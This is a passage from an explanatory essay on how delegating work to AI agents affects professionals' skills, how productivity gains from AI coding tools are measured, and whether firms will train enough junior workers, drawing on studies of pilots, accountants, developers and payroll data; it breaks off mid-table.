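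The pilots could still mostly control the plane by hand. On the way to the airport, with neither aid, they went off course on only one of 48 assignments. They missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds, by an average of 42 knots, and 5 of 48 assigned altitudes, by an average of 732 feet. These are large errors, but the pilots missed no more speeds or altitudes than when they steered by hand with the display to guide them.

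They did much worse when they had to navigate without the computer and its map:

| Task | Pilots who got it wrong, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune in to a radio beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Recognise the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 |
| Fly the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

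Only one pilot completed the whole flight without a serious error. The pilots still knew how to use the equipment, since nearly all of them could tune in to a beacon and reach it. But they struggled to keep track of where they were and work out what to do next.

They also had trouble working out what was wrong when instruments failed. When the altimeter became faulty, all 16 pilots noticed a problem, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned height. When every speed reading was wrong, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

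This is closer to the accountant's position than hand control is. An agent does her typing, but it also tracks what has been done and decides what comes next, the skills that seemed weakest in the pilots.

However, Casner and colleagues had not tested these pilots before they started using automation, so some may never have been good at navigating. The test was also harder than a normal flight, because the researchers disabled warnings about instrument failures and told the copilot not to offer advice. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. This may mean following what the automation does helps pilots keep their skills, or just that less attentive people are worse at navigating.

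Skill at flying by hand may fade as well, in ways that a simple test misses. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) tested airline pilots on a harder task in a Boeing 737 simulator, with more engine thrust on one side than the other. An examiner rated a significant proportion of them as poor. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month kept a steadier speed (a correlation of 0.44, so recent practice accounts for about a fifth of the variation). Their total flying hours made no clear difference.

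Casner and colleagues counted only speed errors of more than 10 knots, while Ebbatson also measured small variations, so pilots may become less smooth long before they become unsafe. Ebbatson's result is only a correlation, and pilots who are bad at flying by hand may avoid doing it. Some told him they hesitated to switch off the automation because doing so raised their workload and the risk of a mistake.

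### Accountants who lost their software

A case from accounting is closer to full delegation. A Finnish IT company with almost 1,000 staff used specialised software for more than a decade to account for its fixed assets (things like computers and buildings that a firm uses for years). For example, if the firm buys a £3,000 server that should last three years, it might record a cost of £1,000 each year. The software did these calculations almost without help. In 2015 the company decided to replace it with a general accounting system that left staff to do them by hand, usually in a spreadsheet.

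For *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues interviewed 16 people about the change, most of them at the company. They concluded that the accountants had lost some of their expertise while the software did the work, and that nobody had noticed until the software was gone. The accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026). One accountant in a later study, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

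Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish between knowing what something is and knowing how to do it. An accountant may still be able to explain what writing off an asset means but no longer remember the steps. The loss could be hard to notice, because she would still sound knowledgeable in a meeting.

The evidence comes from interviews, and nobody tested the accountants before or after. In the first 13 interviews, only two people were directly involved in accounting for fixed assets. Some of the accountants' difficulty may have come from the new system or a heavier workload. In earlier research on business software, one study found no loss of skill, while another found that people knew less about the task but more about the software.

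### Why some people get better

The call-centre staff who stayed faster during AI outages had the opposite experience. Yao reports that in this study, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, the AI assistant raised productivity most among novices and less skilled workers. They had the most to learn from it. However, handling chats faster doesn't necessarily mean handling them better.

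Chess players have also learned from computers. Yao describes research in which training with a chess computer raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, with most of the gain going to weaker players. The computer was their opponent, so the players still had to choose every move they made.

| People | What they still did themselves | Performance without the tool | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
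| Polish doctors | All the examining, nearly half of it without AI | Worse, for disputed reasons | Before-and-after records |
| Norwegian doctors | All the examining, with AI for one period | No clear change | Before-and-after records |
| Airline pilots | Some hand flying, little navigation without a computer | Good control, weak navigation | One simulator test |
| Finnish accountants | Very little of the calculation | Apparently much worse | Interviews |
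| Call-centre staff | Handled the chats, with AI's help | Faster than before they had AI | Records of outages |

The most likely explanation is that people keep the skills they go on using, and may improve at them if the tool gives them good examples, but lose the skills for work that the tool does out of sight. The experienced patent lawyers who did better without AI after three months of using it fit this pattern, because they were still working on their own drafts. The Polish doctors fit it poorly, which is another reason to suspect that inattention or a change in patients caused their result.

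Someone who delegates whole projects is most like the Finnish accountants. The accountant in our example would keep her skill at describing what she wants and, if she checks the results carefully, some of her skill at finding errors. But she would get no practice at working out which of sixty invoices a payment covers. The comparison is imperfect because she could ask the agent to explain its matches and learn from the explanations.

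### How fast skills fade and return

According to research on skill retention, how fast a skill fades depends on the skill and on how well the person learned it. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them from flying for four months, and then tested them again. The pilots' hand control had barely faded, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, doing calculations and keeping track of which steps remained. The experiment is better evidence of fading than the 747 study, because the researchers knew how good the pilots had been at the start.

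US rules allow for this difference. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly by sight without passengers, but pilots lose the right to fly by instruments after only six months without practice. These limits do little to maintain the manual skills of airline pilots, who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation.

Skills don't always fade within months. Casner and colleagues also cite a 2011 paper in an anaesthesia journal whose title says that complex procedural skills last for at least a year after one session in a realistic simulator. The results from pilots don't show that a programmer who starts delegating will forget how to debug within three months. He may have debugged programs for twenty years, and he also gets some practice whenever he checks the agent's work.

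People usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time, but there is little evidence on how quickly professionals recover after relying on automation. The Norwegian study could easily have missed a short-lived loss. Each experienced doctor did about 174 colonoscopies after AI was gone. If a doctor's detection rate had been 6 points lower for the first 20 of these and then recovered, the average would have fallen by only:

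6 × 20 / 174 ≈ 0.7 points

The Finnish accountants may have taken longer to relearn how to calculate by hand. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues began their interviews in late 2016, at least ten months after the decision to drop the software, and accountants still thought they were likely to make mistakes. But even people who regularly calculate by hand make mistakes, so this doesn't show that the accountants had failed to relearn it.

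Slow relearning matters more when people get less warning. If the accountant's agent becomes too expensive, she can spend a few weeks getting back into practice, but if it has been making errors she can no longer see, she won't know she needs to practice.

### Programmers and researchers

There is almost no direct evidence on whether programmers or researchers lose skills they already have. Getting it would require testing the same people without AI before and after a long period of delegation, and the studies so far measure something else. For example, Shen and Tamkin's experiment, which Lenharo presents as a sign that AI erodes skills, tested whether developers learned a library that was new to them. They could have scored badly on the experiment's quiz without forgetting anything.

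The remaining evidence is mostly people's own accounts. Some of Anthropic's engineers thought their skills were fading, and Malouf gave up on a coding test. These accounts show that experienced people notice a change, but not how common or how large the losses are. People who feel rusty may do fine after an hour of practice, and others may have lost more than they realise.

Surveys mainly measure worry about skill loss. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, and 73% agreed that AI may harm collaboration, learning or the growth of developers' skills. Someone worried only about collaboration would also have agreed, and the statement was about possible harm rather than harm that had already happened. Lenharo reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about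 losing skills by relying on AI too much. Such widespread worry is a good reason to test for skill loss, but it is poor evidence of how much has occurred.

To find out more, a software company could give 200 programmers an unfamiliar program with several bugs and record how many they each find in two hours without AI. Half of them, chosen at random, would then work without AI one day a week, while the rest used agents as they liked. If the second group did worse on a similar test twelve months later, that would be good evidence that delegation weakens skills and that practice protects them. The company could test researchers the same way with a flawed experiment, though it would be harder to agree on how many flaws there are.

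### How much unaided practice is enough

The obvious remedy is regular practice without the tool, which Bainbridge recommended for plant operators in 1983. Ebbatson's correlation gives some support for practising often, because hand flying in the previous month predicted performance better than years of earlier experience did. But he didn't identify how much practice is enough, and nobody seems to have done so for any of the jobs discussed here.

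The colonoscopy studies leave it uncertain whether regular work without AI preserves skill. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their work without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, even that much unaided work didn't prevent it. In the three-year study, half of the rooms had no AI, and detection did not fall. Unaided practice may do little for people who are inattentive during it, so it probably matters that they treat it as a test and find out how they did.

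What people practise also matters. Many pilots fly by hand while a display shows them how to move the controls, and Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to maintain their skill at reading their instruments. Programmers who ask an agent for a plan and then type the code themselves have the same problem, because the agent has done the part they are most likely to forget how to do. They would do better to find the cause of a bug, or plan a change, before they see the agent's answer.

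The practice should also include unfamiliar problems. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when instruments failed in the simulator. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. Similarly, an accountant who looks for the same five planted errors every quarter might get good at finding only those five.

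Casner and colleagues also considered having pilots follow the automation more actively instead of switching it off. This would cost less, but people find it hard to concentrate on a system that seldom fails, and the researchers weren't sure training could change that. They thought computer-based simulators were a promising way to practise. Programmers have an advantage because they can practise on a copy of a real program without endangering anyone.

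The cost depends on how much faster people work with an agent. Suppose the programmer works 21 days a month and gets three times as much done on a day with an agent as on a day without one. Each day without it loses two ordinary days' worth of work, out of a possible 63:

| Unaided practice | Output lost |
|---|---|
| One day a month | 3% |
| One day a week | 13% |
| Half of all days | 33% |

Practicing without AI one day a month takes little enough time that a firm could reasonably try it without waiting for better evidence. One day a week is harder to justify unless mistakes are expensive or the firm has seen its people getting worse. The firm could start with one day a month, test its programmers without AI every few months, and add more practice only if their scores fall.

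## How productivity gains are measured

The more an agent raises a programmer's output, the more output he loses by practising without it. Working without the agent one day a week reduces his output by 13% if he gets three times as much done with it, and by about 6% if he gets 1.4 times as much done. Both multiples come from a 2026 survey of technical workers, who gave a median of 3 for their speed and as little as 1.4 for the value of their work.

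Researchers also count code, finished releases, downloads and national output. Each measure would record something different about the accountant's reconciliation tool:

| Measure | What it records about the tool | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | The hours the agent saved in building it | Whether the tool was worth building |
| Amount of code | Four thousand lines | Whether one thousand lines would have done the job |
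| Finished releases | Nothing, because the firm never publishes it | Software that people make for their own use |
| Value to users | The time it saves her each month | Harm to others, such as customers who get wrong bills |
| Output of the economy | Too little to notice | Which tools or people produced a gain |

### Two trials of time per task

The most direct way to measure productivity gains is to time people on the same work with and without AI. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that in an early experiment, developers finished a small program 55.8% faster with GitHub Copilot, which then only suggested code as they typed. But the researchers chose the task, a basic web server, and AI models' training data probably includes many similar programs.

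METR tested developers on their own work instead. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 people who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, each about two hours long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks in advance, they couldn't look more productive by splitting one task into three.

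The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%. People can accurately record their time on every task and still misjudge the effect of AI, because they never see how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse.

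The setting was difficult for AI. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew them very well. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7, which are far weaker than current models. Becker and colleagues warned against assuming the same slowdown in new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial is now better evidence of how badly people judge their own speed than of how much AI helps.

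METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers who worked on more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction is 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both results are compatible with AI making no difference.

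METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time on five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save her 5 hours out of 20, or 25%. But if she submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will show no saving. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial describes holding back important or daunting tasks, so the first result may also have been somewhat too pessimistic.

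Agents also made time harder to record. Some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and then found it difficult to say how long the agent's task had taken. If the accountant spends ten minutes writing a request and then waits three hours for the agent to finish, a trial of full delegation would need to record both the ten minutes of attention and the three-hour wait.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much more. It has also tried a cheaper method that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In February, METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. By these estimates, AI made the staff between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks they used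 it for. However, they may have chosen those tasks because AI was good at them. Epoch AI, which used a similar method on the code of OpenAI's Codex, adds that some of the code would not have been worth writing without AI, so the time saved overstates the gain in productivity.

### Why speed can rise more than value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, and tried to separate AI's effect on speed from its effect on value. For speed, it asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times. It asked about value in three ways, such as how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

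A simple example shows how both answers can be true. Suppose a four-hour task and six hours of other work used to fill the programmer's ten-hour day. AI now does the four-hour task in one hour, and the other six hours of work take as long as before. He spends the three hours he has saved on a dashboard that would have taken him 20 hours without AI. His gain in speed is:

(4 + 6 + 20) / (1 + 6 + 3) = 30 / 10 = 3

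A worker who uses AI to do his usual work and also build a dashboard can truthfully say he is three times as fast if both would have taken him three times as long without AI. But without AI he would have done only his usual work. If the dashboard adds a tenth to the value of his day, his work is worth only 1.1 times as much as before.

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) describes two ways to measure how much AI helps. The first takes the tasks people did before they had AI and asks how much faster they could do them now. The programmer can do 10 hours of that work in 7, which is 1.43 times as fast. The second takes the tasks people do now and asks how much longer they would have taken without AI. For the programmer, the answer is 3 times as long. METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between these two figures. The first leaves out the benefit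 of switching to tasks that AI has sped up, and the second counts those tasks as if people would have done them even without AI.

The gap between the two measures grows as AI's speedup becomes more uneven across tasks. In one of METR's examples, an engineer needs both documents and code changes. If AI doubles the speed of code changes but doesn't speed up documents, the measures give gains of 33% and 50%, so the choice between them hardly matters. If AI makes code changes five times as fast, the measures give 67% and 200%, while the gain in value is 124%.

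The programmer's 1.1 falls below METR's range because METR assumes that people spend their time where it is worth most, and he didn't. If he had spent the three hours on more of his usual work, in the same proportions as before, he would have raised the value of his day to 1.43 times what it had been. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". METR's more technical companion note treats such tasks as the worst case for estimates based on what people do now. The programmer never thought the dashboard was worth 20 hours of his time, so counting it as 20 hours of output must be wrong.

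The survey's figures for value may still be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. Seven people gave at least two answers of 10 times or more. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower answers for value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

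Respondents also estimated that by March 2025 AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. That was during METR's first trial, which found that AI slowed developers down. The respondents could still be right, because they were different people doing a wider range of work, but the developers in the trial were just as sure that AI was helping them.

Respondents also said what they would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. That roughly matches a 1.4-fold increase in the value of their work, since losing AI would then cut that value by 1 − 1/1.4, or about 29%. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit of their staff's work, and suggests asking managers about their staff instead.

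### Counting code

Companies can count code without asking anyone, but AI can easily inflate the count. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of predicted work when they could use AI, even though they took longer to finish their tasks. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, says this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa calculates that coding agents still made researchers more than twice as productive if the new code is as good and concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

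Many studies count pull requests instead of lines of code. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes adding to a program, and a colleague usually reviews it before it is added. Pull requests are a better unit than lines, but a developer can still raise the count by splitting one into two.

The best-known field trials date from when AI coding assistants mainly autocompleted lines of code. Cui, Demirer and colleagues, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, with larger gains for less experienced developers. These trials are good evidence about autocomplete assistants, but a poor guide to the productivity effects of agents that write whole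 programs.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

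AI probably didn't cause all of this. He and colleagues compared developers who had started using AI with others at the company in the same month whose use hadn't changed, and attributed a gain of about 1.5 times to AI at April 2026 levels of use. They are more confident that there was a gain than about its size. Their estimates of the average gain after developers started using AI range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the method. The developers had chosen when to start and how much to use AI, and the company's conditions were unusually favourable to AI use, with no limit on spending.

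There is little sign that developers inflated their numbers, although the target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into more pull requests would have made each one smaller. The number of pull requests that added features or fixed bugs also grew faster than the total number. He and his colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra bug fixes dealt with old bugs or ones that AI had just introduced, so some of the added work may have been fixing bugs created by the rest of it.

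The share of pull requests that developers later reversed did not rise, which rules out a sudden collapse in quality. But a stable share of a larger total can still mean more mistakes. A team that reverses 2% of its changes will reverse 40 instead of 20 if it goes from 1,000 changes to 2,000. The measure also does not count mistakes that nobody has noticed, and people were checking less. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%.

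Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could have been chance. This difference may help explain why METR's first trial, which used old and complex projects, gave such a different result from experiments on small new programs.

Counting each person's output can also miss the extra work it creates for others. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines software projects after Copilot arrived. Total output rose, mainly because less experienced contributors wrote more code. But the most experienced developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. A study of only the less experienced contributors would have found a clear gain and missed the effect on experienced developers.

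Longer hours can look like higher productivity too. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a report by Multitudes, a company that tracks engineering work, on more than 500 developers. The developers merged 27.2% more pull requests, but also submitted 19.6% more work outside their usual hours. If someone produces 27% more in 10% more hours, output per hour rises by only about 15%. At the company that He and colleagues studied, extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

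### From code to software that people use

Finished releases are a better measure of productivity than the amount of code written, because a program has no value to its users until they can run it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, and estimates the effects of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The last column adds the three effects, since people tend to keep using older tools when they adopt newer ones.

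| What they counted | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer | Agents working alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | about +30% |

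A single number from this table could be used to support almost any view of AI. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink at later stages because people still have to review changes and prepare releases, as Amdahl's law would suggest. Agents appear to help with some of these stages. The researchers used the autocomplete results to model how much an increase in lines of code would raise commits and pull requests. Agents working alongside developers raised both by much more than the model predicted, so the gap between gains in code and gains at later stages may narrow as agents improve.

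The release figure may leave out some of the benefit of full delegation. Agents working alone could not publish releases, so the researchers didn't estimate a separate effect for them.

These are also averages of each developer's percentage gain, which can be much larger than the gain in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. This matters here because agents working alongside developers raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and by 62% for the most active quarter.

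Developers chose when to adopt these tools, and they may have done so just as they were getting busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similar developer who had been active in the same week a year earlier. They also studied developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits settled at 23% above their earlier level after developers adopted Docker, compared with 109% after they adopted agents that work alongside them, so being busy is unlikely to explain most of the increase.

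More software doesn't necessarily mean more value to users. Developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total use of new iPhone apps in their first three months didn't rise, and neither did that of new Android apps or Chrome extensions. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

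Demirer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra apps were worse or people didn't have time to find and try them. Ratings and downloads are also poor measures of how much an app helps its users, and a useful app may need more than three months to attract them.

The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where delegation may do a lot of good. The accountant's tool has one user and no downloads, but it might save her two days a month. A researcher could measure that by comparing how long she takes to close the accounts before and after she gets the tool, including the time she spends correcting the tool. Such comparisons are slow and hard to repeat across thousands of firms, which may be why studies more often count code.

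### The output of the whole economy

If AI makes enough workers more productive, the economy should produce more for each hour of work. In an estimate that METR discusses in *Task Substitution and Uplift*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) calculated that use of the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cut the time for a task by 80%, making people five times as fast. The calculation is approximately:

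0.11 × ln(5) ≈ 0.18

The small difference from 17% comes from rounding. The logarithm reflects an assumption that people do more of a task as it takes less time, and that the extra work is worth less and less. If everyone kept the same mix of work as before, saving 80% of the time spent on 11% of the work would free up 8.8% of working time, enough to produce about 10% more.

METR thinks the estimate is probably too high. The fivefold speedup comes from the particular requests people send to Claude, but the calculation applies it to whole categories of work. Someone whose job includes preparing memos may ask Claude to write the ones it can do quickly and write the difficult ones alone. If the speedup applied to only half of the work in each category, the gain would be about 9% instead of 17%.

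The 17% is an estimate calculated from how people use a chatbot, not a measured change in economic output. Checking it against national statistics would be difficult, because they also reflect interest rates, trade and other influences on output. Gains from a new technology can also take years to appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Research that He and colleagues cite suggests that spending on computers raised companies' productivity only once they had also reorganised their work and trained people in new skills. A small gain in the statistics today would therefore be weak evidence that the eventual gain will be small.

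### Skill and understanding

Suppose two firms each have the same agent build the same reconciliation tool, and each saves 60 hours. At one firm, the programmer studies the tool and could repair it himself, while at the other, nobody has looked at the code. The two firms would be equally productive by every measure so far, at least until something goes wrong.

Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) took a broader view of productivity, counting technical expertise and a sense of owning the work among the things that matter. They said that people who know their code well can fix it faster when it fails in use. In METR's terms, lost understanding would reduce the value of the work, but only later, so someone estimating the value of last month's work is likely to leave out this loss.

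Some researchers have begun to measure retention and sense of ownership alongside output. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that students who used ChatGPT performed better but retained less. They considered 45% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 81% for students who could use Google but not AI. Students can feel that code is their own without understanding it, so a study should test understanding directly.

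*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses pull request reviews in public AI projects as a rough measure of human attention. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. For pull requests by "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Reviews are easy to count across thousands of projects, but people can approve changes they don't understand, or understand a program thoroughly without leaving a review.

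A productivity trial could capture changes in skill by assigning each person, rather than each task, to a condition with or without agents. In METR's trials, each developer did some tasks with AI and some without, so any skill they gained or lost would have affected both sets of tasks. METR is considering assigning each developer to a single condition, though it expects this to deter even more of those who don't want to work without AI. This design also needs more participants to detect the same effect.

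Testing all participants without AI before and after such a trial would show any change in skill. To measure understanding, the researchers could ask people how their own finished program works, then put a fault in a copy of it and time the repair. Half of the participants, chosen at random, should make the repair with an agent, to show whether poor understanding still slows the work when an agent can help. The other half should work without one, to show how much they understand on their own.

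The estimate of productivity could then include the repair times. Suppose delegating saves 60 hours at the start, but each later fault takes 8 hours longer to repair because nobody understands the program. The firm is still 36 hours ahead after three faults, but 4 hours behind after eight. If agents can repair the faults just as quickly without help, the firm keeps all 60 hours, though its programmer may have learned very little.

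## Who trains the next generation

A firm that delegates work to agents saves hours now, but if its trainee learns less, the harm comes years later and may fall on another employer. In many professions, juniors learn by doing simple work for someone experienced, and the value of that work covers part of the cost of training them. If agents do the simple work more cheaply, each firm may have good reason to hire fewer juniors, even if every firm will later need experts.

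### Why firms may train too few people

Suppose the trainee costs the accountant's firm £35,000 in pay and supervision, and her work matching invoices is worth £30,000 to it, so training her costs a net £5,000. Once trained, she will produce £60,000 more over her career than she would have otherwise. She gets £40,000 of this in higher pay, and whoever employs her gets £20,000. If there is a 40% chance that she stays, the firm can expect to gain 0.4 × £20,000 = £8,000, which is more than the £5,000 cost, so it trains her.

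Now an agent matches the invoices, and the work left for her is worth only £23,000. The firm can't expect to get back the £12,000 it would spend on training her, so it hires nobody, even though that spending would have produced £60,000. Economists call the benefit that goes to later employers an externality, because the firm that pays for the training has no reason to count it.

The trainee could solve the problem by accepting £4,000 less in pay, since she would earn ten times that later. But she may need the money for rent, and a bank can't repossess what she has learned if she fails to repay a loan. Her employer could make her promise to pay the firm back if she leaves early, but it would struggle to prove how much it had taught her.

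Other employers do hire away well-trained people. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of engineers at a Fortune 500 company. Young engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues were later more likely to leave for better jobs.

### Ide's model

Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School, studies know-how that people can't write down, such as a sense of when a customer's explanation doesn't make sense. In his model, everyone spends half a career as a novice and half as an expert. Experts combine their own judgement with routine work, which novices or machines can do. A novice learns by working beside one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices compete to work for the best experts by accepting low pay, but pay can't fall below zero, so novices can't pay experts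 to take on more of them.

Suppose there are 100 novices and 100 experts, and each working expert needs two novices. The best 50 experts train all the novices, so the next generation is better than this one. If machines take over some routine work and each expert needs only 1.25 novices, it takes 80 experts to employ all the novices. More than a third of the novices now learn from the 30 additional experts, who weren't good enough to hire anyone before. Every novice still has a job, but the best experts' know-how spreads more slowly.

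In the model, long-run growth depends on the number of novices per expert, n, and on how far the best experts are ahead of the rest, θ:

growth per generation = n^θ − 1

With θ = 0.5, growth in this example falls from 41% to 12% per generation, or from about 1.7% to 0.6% a year if a generation lasts 20 years. Output still jumps at first, because machines do the routine work better and more experts are producing.

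An earlier version of Ide's paper, with a somewhat different model, estimates that if AI automates between 5% and 30% of entry-level tasks in the United States, annual growth in output per person falls by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points, from a starting rate of 2%. The estimate assumes that 65% of growth comes from spreading existing know-how and the rest from new ideas. The 65% figure is little more than a guess. Ide took the midpoint of two estimates of how much know-how from abroad contributes, then doubled it, assuming domestic know-how contributes as much. Using 50% or 80% instead changes the upper estimate from 0.35 to 0.20 or 0.54 percentage points, respectively.

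The model may also overestimate the harm because it assumes all routine tasks are equally good training. If agents mostly take over tasks that teach little, Ide expects the loss to be minimal.

A single jump in productivity can't make up for permanently slower growth. For the case in which AI automates 30% of entry-level tasks, Ide borrows a forecast of a one-off 7% gain. Losing 0.35 percentage points of growth a year would cancel that gain in about 20 years. AI could offset the loss for longer if it created new entry-level work, or if it saved experts so much supervision time that they took on more projects and needed more novices in total. It could also become the main source of growth.

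The earlier version considers this last possibility using the example of AI that advises experts. Novices then have less reason to learn, because they expect to rely on the advice later. If AI keeps improving faster than human know-how would have, people are still better off. The danger is that AI improves quickly, people stop learning, and AI progress then slows. Suppose AI starts out 50% better than human experts but improves by 1% a year, while human know-how would have grown by 2%. People would be better off for about 41 years and worse off after that. They would have decades to notice and start training again, but fewer experts to learn from.

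Ide thinks this harm would largely disappear if novices could learn the AI's knowledge by working with experts who use it. That requires AI that can explain its advice, but a company that sells AI may prefer customers who keep needing it.

### Jobs for people aged 22 to 25

The best-known evidence that firms are hiring fewer juniors comes from ADP, a US payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records on between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month to compare jobs by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore this far below where it would have been if it had kept pace:

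1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

The gap in young workers' employment was 15% in July 2025, mostly because firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people tend to have AI do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where people use it more to learn or to improve their own work.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms instead of occupations. They counted a firm as having adopted generative AI if it had advertised for somebody to build the technology into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 US firms had done so. From the start of 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, by about 9% after six quarters. Senior employment showed no similar decline. The fall in junior employment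 was again mainly due to slower hiring.

Junior hiring began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, when AI could do much less of a junior's job than it can now. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. If those firms expected too much, hiring may recover, but agents have since become far more capable.

Young people may also be finding other work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This fits the payroll data, in which total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%. The finding is less reassuring about training, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop is employed but isn't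 learning to program.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have reduced junior hiring without any help from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth:

| Adjusted for | Relative fall in employment, ages 22–25 |
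|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
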